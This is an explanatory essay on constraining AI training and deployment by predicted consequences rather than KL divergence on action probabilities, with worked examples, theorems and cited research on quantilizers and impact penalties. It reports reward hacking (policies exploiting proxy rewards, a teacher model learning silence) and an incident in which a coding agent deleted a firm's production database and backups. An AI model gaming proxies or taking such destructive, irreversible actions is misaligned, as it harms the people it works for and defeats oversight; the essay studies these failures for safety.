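# Limiting an AI System by Its Predicted Consequences Instead of Its Action Probabilities

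## What is compared: action probabilities or predicted consequences

Developers often train an AI system further after testing it, and they want the new version to do its task better without straying far from the behaviour they tested. The usual safeguard limits how far the system's action probabilities may move from those of the tested version. Some researchers propose limiting how far the predicted consequences of its actions may move instead. A system can satisfy one limit and violate the other, because a tiny change in action probabilities can have large consequences and a large change can have none.

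A small firm might use a language model as an office agent that reads mail, edits files and runs commands. Suppose the agent starts a clean-up script, which pauses at the prompt "Delete the customer database? (y/n)". The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it will take each possible action in each situation. At this prompt, the version that the firm tested might have a 2% probability of answering y and a 98% probability of answering n. That version serves as the *reference policy*, which many papers call the base policy. A *trajectory* is the sequence of events from the prompt to the end of the task, including the agent's answer, what the script then does and the next email.

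In a real and worse case on 24 April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider, according to the company founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the provider's system required no confirmation, such as a y-or-n prompt, and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

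### Why anyone limits the distance from a tested policy

Developers can rarely specify fully what they want, so they train a system on a score that stands for it, called the *proxy reward*. The goal behind the score is the *true reward*. The firm might score its office agent by the number of jobs it finishes without calling a human, which is a reasonable proxy as long as the agent behaves much as the tested version did. But if the agent enters "y" at the script's prompt, the script runs to its end and the job counts as finished.

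*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a stream of human drivers. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a fair proxy for commute time. Cars trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely and average speed rose, but the cars stuck on the ramp had arbitrarily long commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so nobody had checked whether speed was a good proxy in that situation.

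Language models show the same pattern. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two summaries a person would prefer, and then trained policies to score well on it. People liked the summaries better after light optimisation, but with more optimisation their preferences diverged from the predictions, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred. Strong optimisation finds the outputs with the highest scores, including some whose scores are wrong.

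### The standard limit

A *divergence* is a number that expresses how different two probability distributions are, zero when they are the same. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in situation $s$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

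the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of the summarisation work, developers subtract this quantity from the proxy reward $r$:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,a)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

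Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the model's output, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used an early version of this form in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their stated reasons included keeping the policy from moving too far "from the range where r is valid" and keeping the outputs varied. They either fixed $\beta$ or adjusted it during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. In one experiment with 24-token continuations (a token is a word or piece of a word), the target was 8 nats.

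In practice, training applies the penalty at every token but the reward model's score only once, after the last token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the penalty as $\beta$ times the difference between the new and old log-probabilities of the token just produced.

This penalty is still the most common remedy for a proxy that goes wrong under optimisation, but it is no longer universal. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out where a fixed rule checks the answer, because it slows training and may not improve results. It is also unclear how much the penalty helps. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it had the same effect on the more accurate of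 two scores as stopping training early, though the paper says this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a bad proxy by limiting how far the policy moves, without improving the proxy itself.

### A cheap change that deletes the database

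Suppose further training raises the office agent's probability of answering y from 2% to 10%. The KL divergence at that prompt is

$$0.10\,\log\frac{0.10}{0.02} + 0.90\,\log\frac{0.90}{0.98} \approx 0.161 - 0.077 = 0.084 \text{ nats}.$$

The deletion has become five times as likely, but the change uses only about a hundredth of the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a short piece of text. An agent that always answered y would use log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, which is less than half of that allowance. Small shifts also add up. Over ten such prompts, each with its own database and answered independently, the chance of at least one deletion rises from 18% to 65%, for a total of 0.84 nats.

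The shift also requires little extra proxy reward. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the reference odds of y against n by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the extra proxy reward for y. Going from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 5.4, which requires $\Delta \approx 1.7\beta$, or 0.17 when $\beta = 0.1$. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a variance of one, so 0.17 would be about a sixth of a standard deviation on their scale.

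A strong objection is that no firm should accept a reference policy that deletes databases 2% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defends KL on this ground, since making an action common incurs a large penalty if the reference policy almost never takes it. If the tested agent answered y once in a million times, a divergence of 0.084 nats would allow that to rise to about 1% instead of 10%. This is a real improvement, but still a ten-thousandfold increase. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the probability of the bad behaviour stays small when both its probability under the reference policy and the allowed divergence are small. The penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not the direction of the change.

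A KL penalty is therefore weak against shortcuts that the reference policy already produces. *ARMOR* (2026), which tested KL penalties in continued training of language models, attributes their failure partly to this weakness, since a policy can collapse onto a few such shortcuts and incur little penalty. Raising $\beta$ to 1.0 restrained all departures from the reference policy, including good ones, instead of targeting the shortcuts.

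### An expensive change that does nothing

The measure that developers use can just as easily give a large value for a harmless change. Suppose the tested agent opens its emails with "Hi" 95% of the time and "Dear" 5% of the time, and the new version always writes "Dear". That one word adds log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. Four more changes like this, such as to the sign-off and the date format, bring the email's total to 15 nats, though the customer learns the same delivery date as before. By this measure, the new version has moved almost 180 times as far as the agent that became five times as likely to delete the database.

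Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered a more extreme case, a policy that matches a chat model 99% of the time and otherwise outputs one very improbable string of tokens, found by an automated search for high reward. They calculated that its KL divergence from the chat model would be 13.35 nats and that it would earn only about 0.026 more reward.

Both errors have one source. If each output leads to one definite next state of the world, the KL divergence between outputs splits into two parts, and *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses this split:

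$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{outputs}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{next states}} + \text{average } \mathrm{KL}_{\text{wording within the same next state}}.$$

The deletion prompt's 0.084 nats are all in the first part of the sum, while the rewritten email's 15 nats are all in the second. A single limit on the sum has to allow the email, so it also allows an agent that always answers y.

In that paper's model, the second part is zero at the optimum, because changing the wording would add nats of divergence without raising the reward. Real reward models' scores do depend somewhat on wording, so training on them changes the wording too. For example, the reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* favoured longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges.

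The choice of what to compare matters more the longer the system acts. When a chatbot gives one answer and stops, small shifts in its behavior have little chance to compound, and Laidlaw and colleagues grant that the ordinary penalty on action probabilities seems to work well there. In their counterexample, with a simulated diabetes patient, a policy was slightly more likely than the reference to give a little less insulin. Its action probabilities stayed close to the reference's, but the patient's typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

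### Comparing consequences instead

A post on the forum LessWrong, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, puts the alternative in a sentence: what we want from an update to a policy is to "minimize the change in the probability distribution over outcomes". As a formula:

$$D\big(\,P_W(O \mid \pi),\; P_W(O \mid b)\,\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The outcomes $O$ are a set of variables describing the world up to a chosen horizon. $P_W(O \mid \pi)$ and $P_W(O \mid b)$ are the predicted distributions of those outcomes if the system follows policy $\pi$ or a baseline $b$. $D$ is a distance between the two distributions, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that distance. The predictions come from a *world model* $W$, which here means anything that predicts what follows from an action, such as a simulator, a learned network, a language model asked to forecast, or a formal model.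 A developer who prefers a penalty to a hard limit can subtract $\lambda D$ from the proxy reward, as with KL.

Suppose the database holds 20,000 customer records, with no other copy, and let $O$ be the number of records lost. At the prompt, the tested agent loses 400 records on average (2% of 20,000) and the new one loses 2,000, a difference of 1,600. Rewording the email loses no records, so it adds nothing to the difference. If the firm can restore the records from a second copy kept elsewhere, answering y causes no permanent loss, and the limit doesn't restrict the agent's answer. The KL divergence between the action distributions would be the same with or without the second copy. The copy only helps if it survives the deletion, and at PocketOS the backups were lost along with the data.

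Anyone who writes down such a limit has four things to settle, and the example is sensitive to each of them.

- **Outcome space.** If $O$ covers only the state of the mail server, the deletion does not register at all. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) credits Armstrong and Levinstein, who in 2017 proposed comparing the world with what it would have been had the system done nothing, with stressing that the description of the world must be a meaningful one.
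- **Baseline.** Against the reference policy the new agent loses 1,600 more records. Against doing nothing, with the script left waiting at its prompt, it loses 2,000 more. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) treats this choice as separate from the choice of distance.
- **Distance.** Moving to consequences does not by itself cure the first error. If $O$ records only whether the database exists and $D$ is KL, the answer is 0.084 nats all over again. The 1,600 comes from a distance that takes the size of the loss into account.
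- **World model.** A forecaster that takes the script for a harmless clean-up of temporary files will predict no loss, and the limit will then permit the deletion.

The limit can act at three points. One is training, where it is part of the objective and shapes the policy over many trajectories, so the agent learns to answer n more often. Laidlaw and colleagues do a version of this by penalising changes in the states a policy visits.

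A *gate* can check an action before it runs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, write this check as two functions. A world model $W$ takes the current context, the proposed action, the safety rules and a horizon, and returns a forecast. A function $G$ then uses the forecast to either admit the action or send it back to the agent for revision. The gate judges only the proposed action and doesn't need the policy's probabilities, so it suits a firm that rents its model from someone else. But it is only as good as its forecast, and Zhao and colleagues found that forecasts of safety risks got markedly worse at longer horizons.

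After an action has run, an *outcome monitor* can observe what changed and stop or reverse the consequences. It does not rely on predicting them, but it needs time to act and something to restore from. At PocketOS the deletion took nine seconds, and according to Techzine the most recent restore point was months old.

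## When a limit on actions is enough and when it fails

A limit on actions is enough if the firm trusts the reference policy, can limit the system's departure from it over a whole task, and still gets the improvement it wants within that limit. In that case it is the better choice, because the firm can compute action probabilities exactly and doesn't have to forecast anything. A limit on actions fails when it applies only step by step, or as an average over a long run. It is also weak when the reference policy is a guess at what trusted people would do.

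### A cost bound with no world model

The best case for limiting actions is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of one such system whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

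A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over whole plans, such as the plans that the tested agent would write. It ranks them by proxy reward and keeps the best ones, until together they hold a fraction $q$ of the reference probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. No plan $x$ can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, so for any cost $c(x)\ge 0$

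$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \;=\; \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{q}\,c(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c].$$

With $q = 0.1$, the expected harm is at most ten times the reference's. This applies to lost records, lost money or any other harm measured by a number that is never negative, and nobody has to list or predict the possible harms. The bound holds even if the proxy ranks the plans badly. No other rule gives a higher expected score while guaranteeing this bound for every possible harm of this kind.

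Suppose 2% of the office agent's plans delete the customer database, so that the agent loses 400 records per plan on average. A 0.1-quantilizer then loses at most 4,000 on average. The loss is that high if the proxy ranks every deleting plan at the top, because those plans then make up a fifth of the ones the quantilizer picks from. With the same ranking and $q = 0.02$, it would delete the database every time. If only one in a million of the agent's plans deleted the database, the 0.1-quantilizer would delete it at most once in 100,000 plans.

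An ordinary KL limit is much weaker here because it bounds only the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, while a quantilizer bounds that ratio for every plan. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from its reference. But a policy restricted only by a KL limit of 2.3 nats can raise the probability of a deletion from one in a million to about 20%.

The firm could build a rough quantilizer today by having the tested agent write 100 complete plans, scoring them, and running one of the best ten at random. Each plan has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the expected cost is at most 100 × 1/10 = 10 times that of a single plan, as before. Training a policy to behave this way is harder, and a participant in a discussion in the research group Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem.

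The guarantee also lowers performance. *When to use quantilization* argues, for one set of assumptions about costs, that quantilizing beats plain imitation only if some actions are both fairly common in the reference and substantially better than imitation. If there are no such actions, the firm might as well keep running the tested agent.

### Why a limit at each step is not enough

An agent that chooses each command after reading the output of the last one has no complete plan in advance. The firm could rehearse the whole task in a simulator, but the simulator would be a world model. It could instead quantilize every step, but then each step can multiply a probability by as much as $1/q$, and $T$ steps can multiply it by as much as $(1/q)^T$. For $q = 0.5$ and 20 steps, that is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

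The full factor can occur in practice. Suppose a clean-up script shows a y/n prompt before deleting each of 20 nightly backups, and the tested agent has a 50% chance of answering y to each. It deletes all 20 about once in a million runs, so at least one backup almost always survives. If the proxy rewards free disk space, y ranks above n at every prompt, so a 0.5-quantilizer always answers y and is certain to delete all the backups, although no single answer has become more than twice as likely.

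To keep the factor for the whole session at ten, the firm would have to set $q$ to about 0.89 at each step, which removes only the worst 11% of the options each time. Alternatively, it can limit the total change over the session. Each of the 20 answers has moved by log 2, or 0.69 nats, for a total of 13.9 nats. A cap of 8 nats on the session would block this change, even though a cap of 0.7 nats per step allows it.

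### What a limit on outcomes adds to a limit on the total

One might expect a limit on outcomes to catch harms that any limit on actions would miss. If the two limits use the same divergence and the limit on actions covers the whole trajectory, it catches nothing extra. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, which holds for every *f-divergence*, a family of measures that includes KL and chi-squared:

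$$D_f(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_x R(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{R(x)}\right), \qquad f \text{ convex},\; f(1)=0.$$

For KL, $f(u)=u\log u$. For chi-squared, $f(u)=u^2-1$.

Let $P(\tau)$ and $R(\tau)$ be the probabilities of a trajectory $\tau$ under the new policy and the reference policy. Assume that a given trajectory leads to each outcome $o$ with the same probability under both. The ratio for an outcome is then an average of the ratios for the trajectories that lead to it:

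$$\frac{P(o)}{R(o)} = \sum_\tau R(\tau \mid o)\,\frac{P(\tau)}{R(\tau)}.$$

A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function (Jensen's inequality). Applying $f$ to both sides and averaging over outcomes gives

$$D_f(P_{\text{outcomes}}\,\|\,R_{\text{outcomes}}) \;\le\; D_f(P_{\text{trajectories}}\,\|\,R_{\text{trajectories}}).$$

For KL, the right-hand side is easy to compute. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves the expected sum of the divergences at each step:

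$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{trajectories}}\,\|\,R_{\text{trajectories}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

In the earlier example of the ten deletion prompts, the total divergence over the trajectory is 0.84 nats. If the outcome is whether the firm loses at least one database, the divergence between outcomes is 0.53 nats. If the outcome is the number of databases lost, it is 0.84 nats, which equals the trajectory total and is the most that any choice of outcome can give.

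A KL limit on outcomes is therefore the more permissive of the two, which lets a firm set a much lower limit and still allow changes like the rewritten email. A firm that limits actions has to grant 15 nats to allow that email, and 15 nats is enough to make certain any behaviour that the reference shows at least once in 3.3 million runs. The email uses none of a limit on outcomes, so a firm that limits outcomes can allow it with a limit of a hundredth of a nat.

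The inequality assumes that the environment responds to the new version's commands as it did to the tested agent's. Suppose a clerk reviewed the tested agent's commands, and the firm drops the review when it installs the new version. The same commands now lead to larger losses. A limit on actions would not detect the difference, even if it covered the whole trajectory, but a forecast that takes account of the clerk could.

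Chi-squared values for individual steps also do not add up to the value for the trajectory. The chi-squared divergence is 0.33 at each of the ten prompts, and the ten values sum to 3.3. But when steps are independent, one plus chi-squared multiplies across them, so the divergence between whole trajectories is 15.9. The divergence for the number of databases lost is the same. A developer who sums chi-squared over steps can therefore miss a change in outcomes that a chi-squared limit on outcomes would catch.

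Distances that account for the size of a loss, such as the Wasserstein distance, fall outside this inequality. Even so, a tight enough KL limit on the trajectory also controls any loss that has a maximum. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds how far any probability can move,

$$\big|\,\text{change in expected loss}\,\big| \;\le\; L_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{trajectories}}\,\|\,R_{\text{trajectories}})}.$$

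A firm with 20,000 records at stake might accept at most 200 more lost records on average. It could safely set the limit on the whole trajectory at 0.0002 nats, but changing the greeting in one email uses 3 nats, so the new version could hardly differ from the old one. The practical reason to look at consequences is that a limit on the whole trajectory can always be made tight enough when the possible loss is bounded, but it may then leave no room for the improvement.

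### Why an average over time is too loose

A system that runs indefinitely has no final total divergence to limit, so a developer might limit the average divergence per step. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in their Theorem A.5 that limiting this average cannot guarantee good results in general.

A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later steps less weight. The step at time $t$ gets the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and these weights add up to one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weighted average covers roughly the next 100 steps. The same weights define a policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of discounted time it spends in each state.

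The core of their counterexample has two states. Picture a server whose backups are running, and an agent that might switch them off for good. At each step the reference policy switches them off with a probability of 1%, and the new policy with a probability of 2%. While the backups are running, the divergence per step is

$$0.02\,\log\frac{0.02}{0.01} + 0.98\,\log\frac{0.98}{0.99} \approx 0.0039 \text{ nats}.$$

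Once the backups are off, the two policies act identically, so the divergence between them is zero. A policy that starts with the backups running and switches them off with probability $p$ per step spends a share $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma(1-p))$ of its discounted time with them running. This share is 50% for the reference policy and 34% for the new one, so the share of time without backups rises from 50% to 66%.

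The same construction works at any horizon. The table shows the effect of doubling the chance of switching off at three discount factors. The averages and sums are weighted by the discount.

| Discount factor | Chance of switching off, per step | Average KL (nats) | Summed KL (nats) | Time without backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% → 20% | 0.016 | 0.16 | 47% → 64% |
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.0013 | 0.13 | 50% → 66% |
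| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.00013 | 0.13 | 50% → 67% |

The average shrinks about tenfold with each longer horizon, while the damage stays about the same. The sum hardly changes, as expected from the data-processing inequality, because it cannot fall below the divergence between the shares of time spent in each state.

For the full theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues add two states where the policies never differ and the proxy agrees with the true reward. In the other two states, the proxy is the opposite of the true reward, so it favours the bad state. They can give the proxy any correlation $r$ between 0 and 1 with the true reward under the reference policy by choosing how often runs start in each pair. At a correlation of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the new policy gains 0.083 of a standard deviation in proxy reward and loses the same amount in true reward. The average divergence over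 all four states is only 0.00033 nats. A penalty proportional to that average would need a coefficient above about 250 to cancel the gain, or about 2,600 at a discount factor of 0.999.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any f-divergence and penalty function a developer picks, some environment and discount factor defeat them. So no penalty on the average is safe in every environment. The theorem doesn't show that such penalties fail in every environment, and in the paper's own traffic simulator a penalty on action probabilities improved on the reference policy. The theorem also doesn't cover a hard cap on the sum or a penalty whose weight grows with the horizon.

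Summing the penalty over steps helps only if the reward is not also summed. Reinforcement learning commonly sums reward over every step, and a penalty summed over the same steps has the same relative weight as if both were averaged. In the four-state example, with a discount factor of 0.99, the summed proxy gain is 8.3 and the divergence is 0.033 nats. The agent incurs the penalty only until it reaches the bad state, but it keeps earning reward afterwards. This particular problem does not arise for a chatbot that earns one score per reply.

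### When the two measures are the same

For chatbots, limiting occupancy measures instead of action probabilities may make no difference. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in two lemmas, for two ways of describing the training.

In Lemma A.6, the system receives a prompt, gives one reply, and the episode ends. A state is a prompt and an action is a complete reply. Since neither policy affects which prompts arrive, the prompt's probability cancels in the ratio of the new policy's occupancy measure to the old policy's. The divergence between the occupancy measures therefore equals the divergence between the policies' reply distributions, averaged over prompts. This holds for KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence.

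In Lemma A.7, each token is a separate action and the text so far is the state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, and the same token always has the same effect on it. Under these conditions, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences at each step. The result holds only for KL divergence, and for the sum, not the average.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two measures to begin to differ as developers train language models over several turns or with tools. Whether they do depends on what the developer counts as the state. If the office agent's state is its full transcript, including every command and tool output, the KL divergence between occupancy measures is still the discounted sum over actions. The tools may behave randomly, but their probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. A developer could therefore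 estimate occupancy measures over transcripts and still end up limiting only action probabilities.

A limit on actions and a limit on predicted consequences differ when the state describes the world but not the wording of the transcript. If the state is the list of files on the server, many different transcripts can lead to the same state, and the differences between them don't count toward the limit on consequences.

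### A learned reference is weaker than the people it imitates

Every limit so far takes the reference policy as given. For a language model, the reference is often a network trained to predict what people write, so its probabilities are only estimates of what people would write. Cohen and colleagues defend KL as a way to keep rare actions rare, but they also argue that it becomes unreliable when the reference is this kind of predictor.

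Part of the problem is that two policies can each have a small KL divergence from a third while one has a large divergence from the other. Suppose the firm's trusted staff never answer y at the deletion prompt, and a model trained on their work gives y a probability of 2%. The staff's divergence from the model is log(1/0.98), or 0.02 nats, so the model seems to imitate them very well. A new policy that answers y 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.084 nats from the model, but its divergence from the staff is infinite because they never give that answer. The firm can measure and limit the policy's divergence from the model, but it cares about the divergence from the staff.

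The gap is largest in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that considers every program that could have produced the staff's behaviour and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For each program that fits the data, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some new event, such as the first request to arrive in 2030, and then pursues high reward by any means. The imitator cannot distinguish the two from earlier data, so if the extra instructions take 20 bits, it must give the switching programs at least one part in $2^{20}$ of its weight. Following them after the event adds at most log $2^{20}$, or 13.9 nats, to a policy's total divergence from the imitator, however long the policy continues.

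This is the idea behind Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues. The bound depends on how briefly one can describe the event, the reward and one further number that sets the target score, but not on how much data the imitator has seen. More data only leaves fewer simple events that have never happened before, and they prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

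They also looked for the effect in a real model. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The more positive the student's replies were, the more reward the teacher earned. Over each 256-token conversation, the teacher was allowed a fixed total divergence of 10 or 20 nats from the original model. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the original model also predicted silence, so staying silent added little divergence. The 10-nat agents moved in the same direction with moderate success.

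GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total divergence, not divergence per token.

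With a budget of $B$ nats, an agent can make a behaviour certain if the reference shows it with a probability of at least $e^{-B}$. For 10 nats, the behaviour needs to appear in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps silent like this in even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates.

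The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not the idealised imitator, and the silent teacher is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not confirm that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. But the trained policy did find a simple behaviour to which the reference model gave some probability, and it then kept to that behaviour with little further divergence from the reference model.

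Replacing the KL limit with a limit on *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability of any event, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues show that under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the proxy gain probability, even with a perfect reference. A finite KL limit at least rules out actions that the reference gives zero probability. Applying the KL limit to outcomes instead of trajectories doesn't fix a bad reference either, because by the data-processing inequality, any policy that meets the limit on trajectories also meets it on outcomes, as long as the reference is the same.

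Cohen and colleagues propose using a *pessimistic* imitator as the reference instead. It keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put the probability of y at 0%, 1% and 2%, the imitator uses 0% for y and 98% for n. The remaining 2% is the probability that it asks a person for help. If the set includes a correct model of the staff, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the staff would, so any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the staff.

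The requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained networks might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approximation when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible account of what the staff would do.

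## Choosing which consequences count and what to compare them with

Whoever sets a limit on predicted consequences has to choose which outcome variables to include, how finely to describe them, how far ahead to predict, which baseline to compare against, and how to allow the change the firm wants. Any one of these choices can make a harmless plan look like the worst available or a harmful plan look like the best.

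Suppose a firm tells its office agent on a Monday to free disk space. The server has 20 GB left and its log file grows by about 7 GB a day, so the disk will be full on Thursday. An emergency rule that everyone has forgotten will then delete the firm's 30 monthly backups. The agent finds three plans that each free 300 GB. It can delete the backups itself, clear 40,000 temporary files from finished jobs, or move 5,000 old staff files to rented cloud storage. The table shows today's state and the forecasts for the following Monday.

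| Variable | Today | Agent does nothing | Delete backups | Clear temporary files | Move files to cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free disk space | 20 GB | 270 GB | 270 GB | 270 GB | 270 GB |
| Files on the server | 600,000 | 599,970 | 599,970 | 560,000 | 595,000 |
| Monthly backups kept | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Monthly storage bill | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 | $250 |
| Hours of slow service | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

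The firm asked for free disk space, so the score excludes it. A crude distance is enough for the other variables. It adds one point for each increase or decrease of 1,000 files, one backup, $5 on the monthly bill or one hour of slow service. Compared with today's state, moving files to the cloud scores 18 points, deleting the backups scores 30, and clearing the temporary files scores 42.

This list ranks the least harmful plan last because it counts temporary files as if they mattered. If the firm counts only files its staff made, the score for clearing the temporary files drops to 2 points and the other two scores stay the same. If the firm also forgets to list the backups, deleting them scores 0 and ranks first.

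### Variables and level of detail

The firm can't avoid the choice by comparing everything, as Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) explain in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted a definition of "low impact" under which even a very powerful AI with a crude goal, such as making paperclips, would make a few more paperclips and disturb nothing else. They compare the world in which the AI is switched on with the world in which a chance fault keeps it off. If the description is complete, no exact state is possible in both worlds, because only one contains a running AI. The KL divergence between the two worlds' probability distributions is then infinite, whatever the AI does.

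Small differences can also grow into large ones. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits, changes his vote and decides a very close election. They don't count this as high impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung such an election. They therefore compare the probabilities of outcomes as predicted beforehand. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* recommends the same, because this averages out disturbances the agent didn't cause, but it reported in 2021 that no implemented method was known to do so. The methods of the time compared one actual course of events with one hypothetical course.

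Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is a coarse description made of a great many unrelated variables. They suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they want millions or billions of such variables. Each world $w$ becomes a list of values $V_w$, and worlds with the same list count as the same world. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any one list:

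$$R = \max_w \big|\,P(V_w \mid \text{on}) - P(V_w \mid \text{off})\,\big|.$$

The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of variables. Only 300 yes-or-no variables give about $10^{90}$ lists, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. The maximum change in any list's probability is therefore a weak measure of distance, since a large overall change can be spread across so many lists that no single probability moves much. Armstrong and Levinstein also exclude variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on. The AI's own electricity use would reveal this, but the whole county's might not, because the AI's share could be lost in the noise.

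Coarse variables do not remove chaos altogether. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* points out that the weather is a coarse variable and still reacts to small disturbances. If ordinary actions such as moving around have large unpredictable effects, the agent either does nothing or has a penalty too weak to prevent real damage.

If the variables are too detailed or not detailed enough, different plans usually get the same score. If the firm's only variable were a checksum of the whole disk, a number that changes whenever any file does, every plan would count as a complete change, and so would letting the log grow. If the only variable were whether the server is running, all three plans would score zero.

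A bad choice of variable is harder to see, because an optimiser shifts its effects to whatever variables the list leaves out. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives another example, in which an AI runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste released. The penalty favours the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would release only harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty either stops production or leaves the toxic reaction as the preferred one. A penalty on the wrong variable can therefore be worse than none, since the AI would have no reason to prefer the toxic reaction without it.

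### Why no list is neutral, and whether a rough one is enough

Toxicity is a better variable than mass, and staff files are a better variable than all files, only because people care about toxicity and staff files. All four variables describe the plant or the server accurately, and neither the physics nor the file system gives a reason to prefer one over another. Whoever writes the list is therefore judging what has value.

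People also find it hard to say what they value by looking at outcomes. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Unless the AI already considers the genocide important enough to point out, he probably won't notice it and will rank that world about the same as one without it. He argues that human values depend on *latent variables*, which people infer from their own picture of the world rather than observe directly. These variables may not correspond to anything in the AI's model.

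The firm has the same difficulty on a small scale. It cares about whether it could reconstruct its accounts after a fraud, but "monthly backups kept" is only a proxy for that, because 30 corrupted backups would count the same as 30 good ones.

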